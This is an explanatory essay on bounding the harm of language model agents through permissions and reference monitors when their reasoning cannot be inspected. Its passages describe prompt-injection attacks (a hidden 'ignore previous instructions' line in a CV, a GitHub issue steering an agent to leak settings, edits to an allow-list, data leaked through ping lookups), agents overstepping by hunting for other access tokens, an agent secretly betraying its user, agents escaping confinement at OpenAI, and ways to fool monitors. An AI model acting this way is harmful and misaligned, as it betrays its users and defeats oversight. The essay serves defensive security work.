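# Limiting what language model agents can do when their reasoning cannot be inspected

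## How agents act and how access control limits programs

A language model agent is a program in which a large language model works through a task by calling outside tools. It searches a mailbox, edits a file, runs a command or clicks through a web page, then uses the result to choose its next step. Access control, a much older branch of computer security, determines which people and programs may perform which operations on which data. It matters for agents because they act with real credentials, and nobody can reliably inspect a model to find out why it chose one action over another. Access control can still limit what an agent does because it checks the action rather than the reason for it.

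### One turn of the loop

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent in the usual way, as a model that calls tools in a loop on a person's behalf. In its example, a user asks an agent to find mentions of an event in recent emails, summarize what happened, and save the summary in a text file. Software around the model puts this request and a description of the available tools into the model's context (the text that the model takes as input). The model then produces a tool call, a short piece of structured text containing the name of a tool, here email search, and the arguments the model has chosen, perhaps the name of the event and a range of dates. The tool call is only text, and nothing has happened to the mailbox yet.

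The surrounding software reads the call and carries it out. This requires a credential, such as a password, an access token, or a browser session where the user is already logged in, and very often the credential is the user's own. The mail server receives a valid request and returns the matching messages. The software adds them to the context, and the model takes the longer text as input and produces another call, to open one of the messages or write the file. The loop repeats until the model produces an answer instead of a call.

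A check can stop a tool call after the model writes it and before the software runs it. Text from outside can also reach the model, because whatever the tools return enters the same context as the user's request.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has a safeguard at both places. Anthropic's March 2026 engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a setting in which file reads, text searches and edits inside the project folder run immediately. A second model reviews most other calls, including shell commands and web fetches, before they run. If it blocks a call, the refusal goes into the context as the call's result, and the agent looks for another way. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in total, the software stops the agent and refers the matter to a person. A separate scan examines what the tools return and adds a warning to anything that looks like an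 attempt to take over the agent. Willison (2026) reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that Anthropic set new sessions on most plans to start in this mode from August 14, 2026.

### Where harmful calls come from

A harmful call can originate in somebody else's words, in a mistake, or in an aim of the model's own.

The first of these is prompt injection, in which someone plants text in material the agent reads and the agent follows that text instead of its user. The term dates from 2022. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score whether a CV meets the requirements and then appends the CV. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application. SQL injection,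 an older database flaw, looks similar: an attacker types a command into a form that expects data. Programmers fixed it with parameterised queries, which pass the data separately so that the database engine never interprets it as a command.

A language model has no such slot. It receives the recruiter's instruction and the candidate's CV as one run of text and predicts what comes next. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete cure like the one databases got. Models have become much harder to hijack since he wrote that in December 2025, but they are not immune. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* cites both a commissioned test of Claude Opus 5, in which no injection succeeded in 72 scenarios run ten times each, and attacks by the researcher Johann Rehberger that worked in three or four runs out of five.

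Agents can also make mistakes without an attacker's involvement. In one case adapted from Anthropic's internal incident log, a user told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent queried the computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though the job could have belonged to someone else. Anthropic distinguishes factual errors like this one from "overeager" behaviour, in which the agent understands the user's goal but goes further than the user would approve. For example, another agent in the log hit an authentication error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other access tokens. The distinction matters for training models but less for access control, because in both cases the agent misjudged what the user allowed.

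The remaining source of harmful calls is misalignment, where a model pursues a goal that its users and developers did not give it. Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that it did not see this in practice, although it evaluates every model it releases for it. That statement covers only Anthropic's own models at that date, and misalignment could have gone unnoticed because a harmful call it causes can look like a mistake to an observer.

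Suppose an agent issues a call to send a file of passwords to an unfamiliar web address. It may be following an instruction in a downloaded document, it may have mistaken the address for one of the user's own servers, or it may be pursuing some purpose of its own. In every case, a permission system checks the operation and the destination against a list of permitted calls, finds no entry, and refuses. Anthropic's post makes the same point about its own safeguard, which blocks the action whatever produced it.

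Permissions block a call that isn't on the list whatever caused it, which is their main appeal for anyone who cannot inspect an agent's reasoning. But they also let through any call that is on the list, whatever its cause. Anthropic's second model, unlike a plain permission list, tries to determine whether the user's messages authorise the action. On 52 real overeager actions, the full system let 17% through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checking model had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. A fixed list avoids this error because it makes no judgement about consent, but somebody has to write the list in advance.

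### The guard at the door

Much of the vocabulary for writing such lists comes from *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975). The paper describes an imaginary wall around each protected object, with a door in the wall and a guard at the door. The guard checks that something the visitor has matches something the guard knows. The paper covers three kinds of violation: reading information without authority, changing it without authority, and preventing a legitimate user from accessing it.

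In security engineering, a reference monitor is the component that checks each request from the untrusted part of a system against the security policy and approves or rejects it, as Christodorescu and colleagues describe it. The monitor belongs to the trusted computing base, the code and data that must work correctly even under attack. In an agent system, the obvious place for the monitor is between the model writing a tool call and the system executing it, with the model treated as untrusted.

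Access checks are of little use if a program can get around them. Saltzer and Schroeder therefore require complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." The rule covers start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal running, and it requires a foolproof way of identifying where each request comes from. They are also suspicious of systems that save time by remembering an earlier approval, because the authority may have changed since.

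The policy that a monitor enforces also needs protection. Amp, a programming agent from Sourcegraph, kept its list of commands that could run without approval in a settings file that the agent could edit. Christodorescu and colleagues describe how an attacker could use prompt injection to make the agent add malicious commands to the list, which would then run automatically. The check before each command can work as designed and still allow these commands, because the attacker has changed the policy it consults. They treat this as a failure of a separate requirement, tamper resistance, which means that the programs being controlled cannot alter the monitor or its policy.

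The best-known rule for what an access policy should allow is Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege, under which every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason is that this limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves fewer programs to investigate if a privilege is misused. In their airline example, a reservation agent can make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names he can supply, and a boarding agent can also print the passenger list for flights he is responsible for. The airline may withhold that list from the reservation agent, even if nobody suspects him of anything, so that police requests for it go to the right level of management.

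The related principle of fail-safe defaults is that an access policy should list what is allowed rather than what is forbidden. A mistake in a list of permissions usually blocks something legitimate, and somebody complains, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions usually lets something through, and nobody notices in normal use. Claude Code has a small example of the second problem. Users of its manual mode often set up broad rules that approve whole classes of command, so auto mode discards the rules known to let an agent run arbitrary code. Anthropic concedes that any list of such rules will be incomplete.

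Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings rather than as a recipe for a secure system, because preventing all unauthorised use is a negative requirement. To prove that a system meets it, one would have to anticipate every possible threat.

### Access control lists and capabilities

Access rights can be represented as a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each resource, where each cell lists the operations that the user or program may perform on the resource. An access control list stores a column of this table with its resource, as when a file carries the names of those who may read it. The table can also be stored by row, so that each program holds its own set of capabilities. A capability here is an unforgeable token that names a resource and carries the right to use it. Saltzer and Schroeder compare it to a ticket. Computer scientists at the Massachusetts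 Institute of Technology described programs running under lists of capabilities in 1966, during early research on time-sharing.

Access control lists and capabilities store the same table, but *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) argues that they stop being equivalent once programs run and make requests. Under access control lists, a program refers to a file by a name that carries no rights, so the system has to find the right separately by looking up who made the request. A capability both identifies the file and carries the right to use it.

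The methods also differ in which subjects they can distinguish. Administrators write access control lists for user accounts because accounts change slowly enough to track, while running programs start and stop constantly. A program therefore normally carries all the authority of the person who starts it. Miller and colleagues knew of no access control list system that treated individual running programs as separate subjects. An access control list does not distinguish an agent running under its user's account from the user, so least privilege is hard to apply to the agent even when the lists are carefully written.

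Miller and colleagues use the term ambient authority for authority that a program uses without selecting it. They compare it to a world where doors have no keys and open automatically for people who are allowed through. The Unix file system works this way. A program tries to open a file by name without presenting a credential. If the attempt succeeds, the program has no way to determine which of its privileges allowed it.

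Most capability systems make capabilities unforgeable by storing them apart from ordinary data, so that no program can create one by writing the right characters. This matters for a language model, which can write any file name or web address it has come across and can guess others. Under ambient authority, writing the name is enough whenever the account has access, but it achieves nothing in the kind of system Miller and colleagues favour. They note an exception, a family of designs in which a capability is a secret string. The access tokens that the agent in Anthropic's log searched for are closer to that family, because such a token generally works for whoever finds it.

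### The confused deputy

Hardy's short 1988 article *The Confused Deputy* is the standard demonstration of what goes wrong under ambient authority. It describes an incident from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Hardy calls the story nearly true, with inessential details changed.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory named SYSX. Customers who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. Tymshare's staff later changed the compiler to also collect statistics on which language features people used and write them to (SYSX)STAT, so they gave it a "home files license", which let it write to files in its own directory. That directory also contained the company's billing records, (SYSX)BILL.

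Then a customer found out the name (SYSX)BILL and gave it to the compiler as the place for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system to open the file for writing. The operating system checked that the compiler had a license for that directory and opened the file, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

The relevant part of the access table, at the moment of the request, looked like this:

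| | (SYSX)STAT | (SYSX)BILL | The customer's own output file |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer | no access | no access | write |
| The compiler, run by that customer | write, from the license | write, from the license | write, from the customer |

Mediation worked here. The system checked the request against the policy, and the policy allowed it. But the compiler's row mixes authority from two sources, and the compiler had no way to tell the system which one it meant to use. It should have used its license to write statistics and the customer's rights to write debugging output. Hardy therefore calls the compiler a confused deputy.

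Least privilege would have only partly solved the problem. The compiler needed access to one file, but its license covered the whole directory. A license for (SYSX)STAT alone would have saved the billing records. But a customer could still have named (SYSX)STAT as the output file and wiped out the statistics, and Hardy notes that this file needs protection too. Narrowing the compiler's permissions further can't prevent this, because the compiler needs to write to that file.

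Checking file names does not solve the problem either. If the compiler refused every file outside the customer's directory, it would block people with good reasons to send output elsewhere. If it refused everything in SYSX, it would block those with legitimate access to that directory, which did not yet have its name when the programmers wrote the output code. If it refused only (SYSX)BILL, someone would have to add another rule for each new sensitive file. Tymshare tried a more general fix, a system call that let a program state which of its two authorities it was using. This worked for the compiler, but some other applications needed more than two authorities, and some authorities had nothing to do with files. By Hardy's last count, the rule for whether a program could open a file contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

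Capabilities prevent this error because a capability both identifies a file and grants the right to use it. The compiler holds a capability for the statistics file and uses it when it writes statistics. For debugging output, the customer passes the compiler a capability for the file he wants, and the compiler writes to that file. A customer with no right to the billing records has no capability for them to pass. He may know the name (SYSX)BILL, but the compiler no longer accepts a file name, so he cannot supply the name while the compiler unwittingly supplies the right to use the file.

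Miller and colleagues acknowledge that a program with distinct keys can still become confused if it tries each key until one works. The program has to keep track of what each key is for, and no security model stops people from writing programs that don't.

An agent that reads a stranger's text while holding its user's credentials is in the same position as the compiler. The user's login corresponds to the compiler's home files license, and the stranger corresponds to the customer who knows the name of a file he has no right to use. Christodorescu and colleagues describe such an attack on ChatGPT Operator, an OpenAI agent that worked in a web browser. A user asked the agent to investigate an issue on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and discuss its faults. The issue contained a link to the attacker's page, which instructed the agent to visit the settings page of another website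 where the user was already logged in, copy the personal details there, and paste them into a box on the attacker's page. The attacker's page captured the details as soon as they were pasted. The attacker could not have opened the settings page himself, but he could direct the agent to it, and the agent had access through the user's session. To the other website, the visit looked like a logged-in customer viewing his own settings.

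Capabilities would help the agent, though less than they help the compiler. If the agent had held a capability for only the one GitHub issue, it could not have followed the attacker's directions to the settings page. Capabilities help less when a task requires access to both private data and a stranger's text. Hardy's compiler had one piece of code for statistics and another for debugging output, so each could hold its own capability and use it for its own purpose. A language model takes in the user's request and the stranger's text as a single input, and nothing guarantees that it will keep the purposes separate. Even if it holds only the capabilities its task requires, it may use one of them on the stranger's behalf.

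This is why David C calls language models "inherently confusable". He argues that programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but can only make a model's confusion rarer and limit the damage. He repeats a rule from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. Under this rule the Operator attack fails, because the stranger who wrote the GitHub issue had no right to see the settings page, so an agent that has just read the issue would have none either. But an assistant that reads email from the public could no longer look up a customer's account to answer, which may be the whole reason for having the assistant.

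Can an agent's permissions still limit the harm it does when nobody can tell why it issues its calls? And what harm can it still do if its job requires permission to read sensitive data?

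## What it means that an agent's reasoning cannot be inspected

Most models that run agents write out some working, called the chain of thought, before they call a tool. This text is the closest thing an overseer has to a record of why the agent made the call. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that overseers can search it for signs that a model intends to misbehave. They also warned that this method misses some misbehaviour and might not remain available.

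An overseer who reads this text may still not learn why the model made a call. The model may have written nothing relevant, or it may have written something other than the real reason. The text may also contain the real reason but be too long or too technical for anyone to check, which is the only one of these problems that a better reader would solve.

### Unwritten, unfaithful and unmanageable reasoning

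A language model produces each word by passing numbers through many layers of arithmetic, and it can do a good deal of reasoning in those layers without putting it into words. If it chooses a tool call this way, the overseer sees only the request and the call, and reading them more carefully won't reveal the reasoning in between. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that safety researchers see a move in this direction in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which appears to do less of its reasoning in visible text. Somebody might learn to interpret the arithmetic itself, but that would take different tools from the ones used to review text.

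An agent's reasoning is unfaithful when the reason it writes down is not what produced its action. This need not involve deceit, since a model can generate a sensible explanation that had little to do with what it did. A careful reader will catch some cases, such as when the agent writes that a file is private and then sends it to a stranger. But when the explanation is coherent and fits the action, a reader can't tell from the text alone whether it is faithful, because a model that did act for the stated reason could have written the same words.

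Training may do more than closer reading to make a model's reasoning inspectable. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its own output. Bakker and Anwar measure this as mutual information, roughly how much less uncertain a reader is about the output after seeing the reasoning. The extra stage improved monitoring in all three models they tested, whose reasoning earlier training had made harder to monitor, for instance by compressing it. This is encouraging, but reasoning can predict an output without explaining it. For example, "I will now email the contract to the lawyer" accurately predicts the agent's next tool call but doesn't explain why the agent is sending the contract.

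An agent's reasoning can also be too long or too technical for a reviewer to check. The agent may give an honest account of its plan somewhere in fifty thousand words of reasoning, or justify a change to a program with an argument that only a specialist could follow. Reviewers could check such reasoning if they had more time, more expertise, or software that reads faster than people do.

### How readable the reasoning is now

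In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that leading models had little control over what they wrote in their reasoning, which made the text more useful to an overseer.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, found that better pretraining improves a model's ability to reason without writing anything down, and that later training can increase its control over what it writes. Wang's team expects models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they improve, but calls its measures of both abilities imperfect proxies.

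The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, came to a similar view from testing models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that newer models solve harder problems without visible working and are better at controlling what their reasoning shows when told to. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) adds that some properties that monitoring depends on are weakening faster than the institute anticipated.

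Developers are unlikely to stop improving pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Those improvements are making reasoning harder to read, so an access policy that works only while reasoning stays readable may stop working.

### Two identical emails

Suppose a user is selling a small business and lets an agent handle the correspondence. The agent emails the draft contract to a lawyer. It might do this because the user needs advice before signing. Or it might have worked out from old messages that the lawyer also advises the buyer, and send the draft so that the buyer will find out how low the user would go. The tool call is identical in both cases, including the address, message and attachment.

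A rule about actions takes a call as its input and returns "allow" or "refuse", so it has to return the same answer for both emails. The rule could also consider the agent's earlier actions, such as which files it opened. That helps if those actions differ, but an agent trying to help may have opened the same old messages. If the actions match and the rule has no other information, it either lets the malicious email out or keeps the user from getting legal advice.

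An overseer who could reliably see the agent's reasons could allow one email and stop the other. When the reasoning is opaque, the overseer cannot base the decision on intent and has to use facts about the call and its surroundings.

If the lawyer does advise the buyer, a well-meant email gives away the user's terms just as surely as a malicious one, and a rule against sending contracts to the buyer's advisers would rightly stop both. The damage from a tool call depends on what the call does, whatever the motive. Knowing the agent's intent would mainly help to predict what it does next. An agent that sent the draft to hurt its user will probably try something else, and a rule that checks only the email gives no warning of that.

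### Training, abilities and permissions

Someone who wants to prevent the malicious email could train the model to have no tendency to act against its user, ensure that it lacks a skill needed to cause the harm, or leave the model unchanged and restrict which calls the surrounding software will carry out.

Only training addresses the malicious email directly, since a model without the harmful aim would not send it. But it is hard to tell whether the training worked. Developers judge a model by how it behaves in tests and by what it writes, but here the behaviour is the same in both cases and the writing may be absent or misleading. A model may also behave well in every test but badly in a situation nobody tested.

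Removing an ability is suited to preventing harms that need a specialised skill, such as breaking into a computer. It would not help here, because the malicious version requires the same skills as the helpful one, reading a mailbox and writing a polite message, and an assistant without them is useless.

Restricting an agent to a list of permitted tool calls limits what it can do, whatever its aims. But if the list includes emailing contracts to a particular lawyer, the restriction will not block a malicious email of that kind.

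### Two attempts to limit abilities

In *No More, No Less*, Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026) apply least privilege to the inside of a model. They use "privilege" to mean the amount of internal computation available for a request, not access to files or tools. They argue that a model trained to refuse dangerous questions still holds the answers in its weights, the numbers learned in training, and that an unusual prompt may bring them out. They would rather make part of the network unavailable.

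Much of a language model's computation consists of multiplying lists of numbers by large matrices. Rauba and colleagues replace a matrix $W$ with the product of two other matrices, $B$ and $A$, which amounts to writing it as a sum of simple pieces. A setting $g$ determines how many of the pieces the model can use:

$$W(g) = \sum_{i=1}^{g} b_i a_i$$

Here $b_i$ is column $i$ of $B$ and $a_i$ is row $i$ of $A$. At the highest setting, the sum closely matches the original matrix. At a lower setting, the later pieces drop out, and the layer can produce only a narrower range of outputs. The networks are "nested" because each setting keeps all the pieces from the one below, so raising $g$ only adds to what the model can compute.

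Cutting pieces out of a finished model damages it badly, so the team first trains it further in its new form. Each training step runs the model at the full setting and at a lower one picked at random, so it learns to function at both. In use, one component gathers signals about the incoming request, another picks the setting, and a third applies it. The stored weights don't change, so the system can use the full model again for the next request.

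The experiments used two small models, Pythia-1B and Qwen2.5-0.5B, which have about one billion and half a billion parameters. On a task of checking whether brackets balance, Pythia-1B lost accuracy as the setting fell, most of all on difficult examples. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the researchers lowered the setting only in selected parts of the network and found combinations that reduced scores on chemistry questions, or on chemistry and biology together, while scores in other subjects held up. They also used probes, which are simple classifiers that detect whether the network still carries some piece of information. The probes largely failed at low settings too, which suggests that the model had lost the ability and was not just failing to use it.

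Nobody yet knows whether this would work in a model thousands of times larger. Rauba and colleagues warn that adaptive prompting or further training may restore suppressed abilities, and they don't offer the method as a guarantee on its own. The method also depends heavily on the component that picks the setting. If that component bases its choice on the request, whoever writes the request has some influence over how much of the model is available.

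Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, used a blunter method on a much larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that the company noticed the model getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws during the later stages of training. Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is trained to repeat what succeeds. Because it planned to publish the weights for anyone to download, Moonshot removed the security data from both stages and kept the general programming tasks.

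The company then ran an internal test on versions of the model trained with and without the security data. Each task gives the model a program with a recently disclosed flaw, the program's source code and a short hint, and the model has to make the program run code of the model's choosing. The version trained with the security data solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version, trained without it, solved 81.0%.

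The released model still solves about four in five tasks, although its failure rate doubled from 9.5% to 19%. Maier notes that it remains substantially better at this than its predecessor, Kimi K3. Moonshot deliberately kept the model's understanding of programs, which is needed both to repair flaws and to exploit them. It said it aimed only to avoid releasing open weights that went beyond what closed models could already do. Anyone who downloads the weights can try to train the missing material back in.

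### Why the model counts as untrusted

There is a serious case for relying on training alone. Permission systems take work to build, can slow agents down, and can block useful actions along with harmful ones. Models also keep getting harder to hijack, and Claude Opus 5 resisted hijacking in all 720 runs of its commissioned test. Training can also prevent the malicious email to the lawyer, which permissions allow. If a model reliably did what its user would want, a list of permitted calls would mostly hinder it.

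*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers from Google, Nvidia, three American universities and elsewhere, grants that defences inside the model can substantially reduce successful attacks, but argues that the model must still be treated as an untrusted component. This means that the case for the system's security should not rest on any assumption about how the model will behave, including whether it is loyal or misaligned. Operating systems are likewise designed without assuming that the programs they run are well behaved.

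One reason is that instructions in ordinary language are ambiguous, so a model that decides for itself what the user authorised will sometimes decide wrongly, even with no attacker involved. For example, "Send the contract to the lawyer" is ambiguous if the user has two lawyers. Another reason is that a model may respond differently when it runs again on the same input, and even a model set to respond identically each time may take a forbidden action when an attacker alters the input. The paper also cites earlier work on image recognition, where attackers repeatedly got past defences that relied on the model itself.

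The Opus 5 result doesn't settle this. Even if all 720 runs were independent, zero successes would only show, with 95% confidence, that attacks like those in the test succeed less than about 0.4% of the time. Repeats of the same scenario are not independent, so the real bound is looser. An attacker can also send thousands of messages and reword them after each failure. A very low success rate is much less reassuring when one success could empty a bank account than when the worst outcome is a muddled calendar.

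So the reply refutes the claim that training is enough by itself, but training is still needed. The paper accepts that a well-behaved model reduces the burden on other defences, and that enforcing a policy doesn't show that it captures what the user wanted. It is still disputed whether most serious harms require a call that a sensible policy would refuse. If they do, an outside check is worthwhile. If most of them instead resemble the email to the lawyer, much of the prevention still has to come from training.

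Treating the model as untrusted also means treating it as a possible attacker of the guard. Some critics doubt that any guard will hold, because a sufficiently able model may find flaws in whatever confines it. They can point to an incident at OpenAI in which agents broke out of their confinement during internal training and evaluation, with some safeguards off. The agents compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, with no outside attacker directing them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* attributes this to failures of complete mediation, least privilege and control over information flow, and concludes that containment needs better implementation. That diagnosis is reasonable, but it also means that a leading developer had not met the conditions containment depends on. Limiting a model's ability to break into computers could help, since it would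 make the model less likely to break through its guard.

### A language model as judge

A second language model is an attractive monitor because it can take into account things that a fixed list leaves out. For example, it might detect from the old messages that the lawyer also advises the buyer. It can also read fifty thousand words of reasoning far faster than a person, which solves much of the problem of length. AISI says it is typical for one leading model to monitor another by reviewing its actions and reasoning.

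But the judge works from the same record that a human overseer would. It has no reasoning to read if the agent wrote none, and no independent way to check an account that is coherent but false. The record is the same for both emails to the lawyer, so the judge cannot tell them apart either. It might still allow one and refuse the other, but only by chance, because a language model can answer the same question differently on different occasions.

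An attacker can also target the judge in the same way as the agent, because the judge has to read the call and often some of the material around it, part of which the attacker may have written. Suppose a planted instruction takes over the agent once in a hundred attempts, and the judge misses one bad call in ten. If the two failures are independent, one attempt in a thousand succeeds. If every attack that takes over the agent also gets past the judge, one in a hundred succeeds, and the judge adds no protection. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites research in which attacks got past a model and its guard together, even though the attacker had separately prepared the part aimed at each.

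No one can specify exactly which actions a language model judge should allow after which histories. By contrast, an engineer can compare an ordinary reference monitor's program with a written policy and, in principle, prove that it enforces the policy. Developers can measure how often the judge errs on a set of examples, as Anthropic did with overeager actions, but attackers will look for examples unlike those. The judge's reasons for approving a call are also no easier to inspect than the agent's.

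A judge that can only refuse calls is still worth having. When every call must pass both the permission list and the judge, a judge that fails leaves the agent with only the permissions on the list. But if the judge can approve calls that the list forbids, or write the list itself, an attacker who fools it gives the agent new permissions. The reference monitor will not prevent this, because it enforces whatever policy it is given.

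## The argument that permissions limit harm whatever the agent decides

The risk of deploying an agent depends on how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026). Anthropic wrote that safeguards and training had steadily reduced the likelihood, but that the possible damage keeps growing as agents gain abilities and access. A year earlier, the company would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, but it now grants that access routinely.

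Permissions can limit the possible damage even when nobody can estimate how likely the agent is to go wrong. The argument for this has four premises:

1. Every effect the agent has on the outside world passes through the monitor before it happens.
2. The agent cannot alter the monitor or its policy.
3. The policy matches what its owner meant.
4. The worst sequence of actions that the policy permits is tolerable.

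If all four hold, the harm is tolerable whatever the agent decides to do.

The premise about the owner's meaning matters because owners judge whether the worst permitted sequence is tolerable by the policy they believe they wrote. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, describes a gym's agent whose permission specified which endpoint it could call but not whose reservation it could act on. An owner who thought of that permission as "manage this member's bookings" would have worked out the worst case for the wrong policy.

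### The bound

Let $R$ be the agent's set of permissions and $T(R)$ the set of all action sequences that the monitor would let through under those permissions. Let $h(\sigma)$ be the harm that results if the sequence $\sigma$ takes place. The most harm the agent can do is then

$$H(R) = \max_{\sigma \in T(R)} h(\sigma)$$

This formula does not depend on the agent's reasoning. The reasoning determines which sequence the agent picks, but the maximum covers every sequence it could pick, including ones no sensible agent would choose. Two agents with the same permissions in the same setting therefore have the same bound, even if one is far more likely to cause harm close to it.

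The bound also cannot rise when the owner removes permissions. If $R'$ is what remains of $R$, the monitor lets through nothing under $R'$ that it would have stopped under $R$. So $T(R')$ is a subset of $T(R)$, and the maximum over a subset cannot be larger:

$$R' \subseteq R \;\Rightarrow\; H(R') \le H(R)$$

This applies only to the worst case. If the owner takes away an agent's permission to cancel payments, a well-behaved agent can no longer undo a mistaken payment, and actual losses may rise. The limit on worst-case losses does not change, because the most harmful sequence of actions never included a cancellation.

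The difficult part is $h$, because it has to count every consequence of a sequence, including what other programs and people do as a result. These consequences can go far beyond what the list of permissions suggests.

### Payments and patient files

Suppose an agent has a payment tool that pays only the suppliers on a list and accepts at most ten calls a day, each for up to 50 euros. The owner can lose at most 500 euros a day, whether the agent misreads an invoice or a stranger hijacks it. If the owner cuts the limit to five calls a day, the maximum loss falls to 250 euros.

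The list of suppliers doesn't lower the figure, but it means that a thief can't be paid unless they or an accomplice are on it. The monitor has to keep the count itself and handle simultaneous calls correctly. If two calls arriving together could each pass as the tenth, the real limit would be higher than 500 euros. Because the limit is daily, an agent that nobody checks for thirty days could lose 15,000 euros, so an owner may also want the permission to expire or to have a fixed total. The figure counts only the money that leaves the account, so any harm from a bounced rent payment would be additional.

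Suppose a hospital's agent may read patient files and write free text. The formula still applies, but nobody can put a comparable figure into it, because one sentence could reveal a diagnosis to a patient's employer or give a nurse the wrong dose. A cap of ten messages a day doesn't help much, because there is no known maximum damage per message to multiply by ten, as there is when each payment is limited to 50 euros. The hospital can restrict who receives the text and which files the agent opens. This may reduce the worst case a good deal, but the hospital still has to decide whether the remaining worst case is tolerable without being able to calculate it.

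### Which policies a monitor can enforce

A monitor can also detect exactly when the agent is about to break the payment limit. Fred Schneider worked out which policies have this property in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000). He considered monitors that watch a program run one step at a time and halt it if the next step would violate the policy. Such a monitor has information about the steps so far, but not about what the program will do later or what it would have done in another run.

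Let $p(\sigma)$ mean that the run $\sigma$ is acceptable. The monitor has only one run in front of it, so the policy must judge each run separately. A set of possible runs $S$ then satisfies the policy exactly when every run in it is acceptable:

$$S \text{ satisfies the policy} \iff p(\sigma) \text{ for all } \sigma \in S$$

The monitor also can't excuse a bad beginning in the hope of a good ending, because the program might stop before it gets there. If a finite beginning $\tau$ is unacceptable, every continuation of it must be unacceptable too:

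$$\neg p(\tau) \;\Rightarrow\; \neg p(\tau\sigma) \text{ for all } \sigma$$

Finally, the monitor has to be able to reject a bad run after finitely many steps. Writing $\sigma[..i]$ for the first $i$ steps of $\sigma$:

$$\neg p(\sigma) \;\Rightarrow\; \neg p(\sigma[..i]) \text{ for some } i$$

Computer scientists call policies that meet these conditions safety properties, meaning roughly that some specified bad thing never happens. The term comes from program verification, not AI safety. Schneider's theorem is that monitors of this type can enforce only safety properties. They can't enforce every safety property, because a monitor may be unable to prevent the bad thing even when it can detect that it is about to happen. For instance, a monitor can't enforce a rule that nobody waits more than a minute for a resource, because it can't stop time from passing. Basin and colleagues (2012) later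 refined the theorem by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe.

Access control passes the test because every violation ends with an attempt at a forbidden operation. The payment limit also passes, since the agent would break it at the eleventh payment of the day. Schneider represents a policy as an automaton, a simple machine whose current state records what matters about the past. His example is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The automaton starts in a "no file read" state, moves to a "file read" state when the program reads a file, and from then on rejects any attempt to send. An automaton for the payment limit would need a state for each possible number of payments made that day.

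A guarantee of service fails the test. Suppose the rule is that a customer who has paid must eventually receive the goods. However long the seller delays, it could still deliver, so the monitor can never declare a violation. The monitor can stop the seller from doing anything else after taking the money, but it can't make the seller deliver. For the same reason, permissions can't make an agent do its job. The set $T(R)$ always includes the sequence in which the agent does nothing, so if failing to raise an alarm could kill someone, the bound on harm already includes that death.

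Monitors also cannot enforce information flow policies exactly, because whether one run leaks a secret depends partly on what happens in other runs. Monitors designed to prevent leaks enforce a stricter rule, such as a ban on sending after reading, and block harmless messages along with the leaks.

Even an enforceable rule can fail to do what its owner intended. Schneider points out that the rule against sending works only if its author has identified every way to send a message, and some ways may be buried deep in the system. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes such a flaw in Claude Code. Claude Code asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown addresses. But its developers had not thought of `ping`, which checks whether another computer responds, as a way to send a message, and the agent could run it without approval. Before `ping` contacts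 a computer, it looks up the computer's name, and the lookup can carry stolen data to an attacker's server.

The same systems researchers would like a language model to write the policy from the owner's plain-language instructions, with a proof that the formal version matches them. Ideally, the policy would allow the same actions as the instructions in every situation the agent could reach. But "do not share sensitive data" doesn't settle what counts as sensitive, and any automatic check of the match has to interpret the same ambiguous words. The researchers regard this as an open problem. Until somebody solves it, the monitor may correctly enforce a policy that differs from what the owner meant.

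### Credentials the agent does not have

The claim that permissions limit harm is strongest for permissions that the agent never receives. Noyan (2026) writes in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* that "a credential that does not exist in an agent's context cannot be misused", however the agent reasons and however good it is at evading detection. An attacker can defeat a system that watches for suspicious behaviour by finding one form of attack that it misses, whereas withholding a credential does not depend on recognising attacks.

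Companies usually give an agent every tool its role might need, whatever the task. Noyan proposes issuing credentials task by task. The agent would get a credential only if its role allows it and a separate classifier predicts that the task requires it. Other rules would prohibit dangerous combinations, so an agent with access to a company database, for example, couldn't also email outsiders.

Noyan's design still needs trusted components. The classifier reads a description of the task, and an attacker who can influence that description may cause it to grant too much. Noyan acknowledges this, and notes that even then the classifier can grant at most what the role allows, minus the prohibited combinations. An owner should therefore calculate $H(R)$ from the role's limits and the prohibitions alone, even if the classifier nearly always grants less. Noyan has not yet measured how well the full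 design works.

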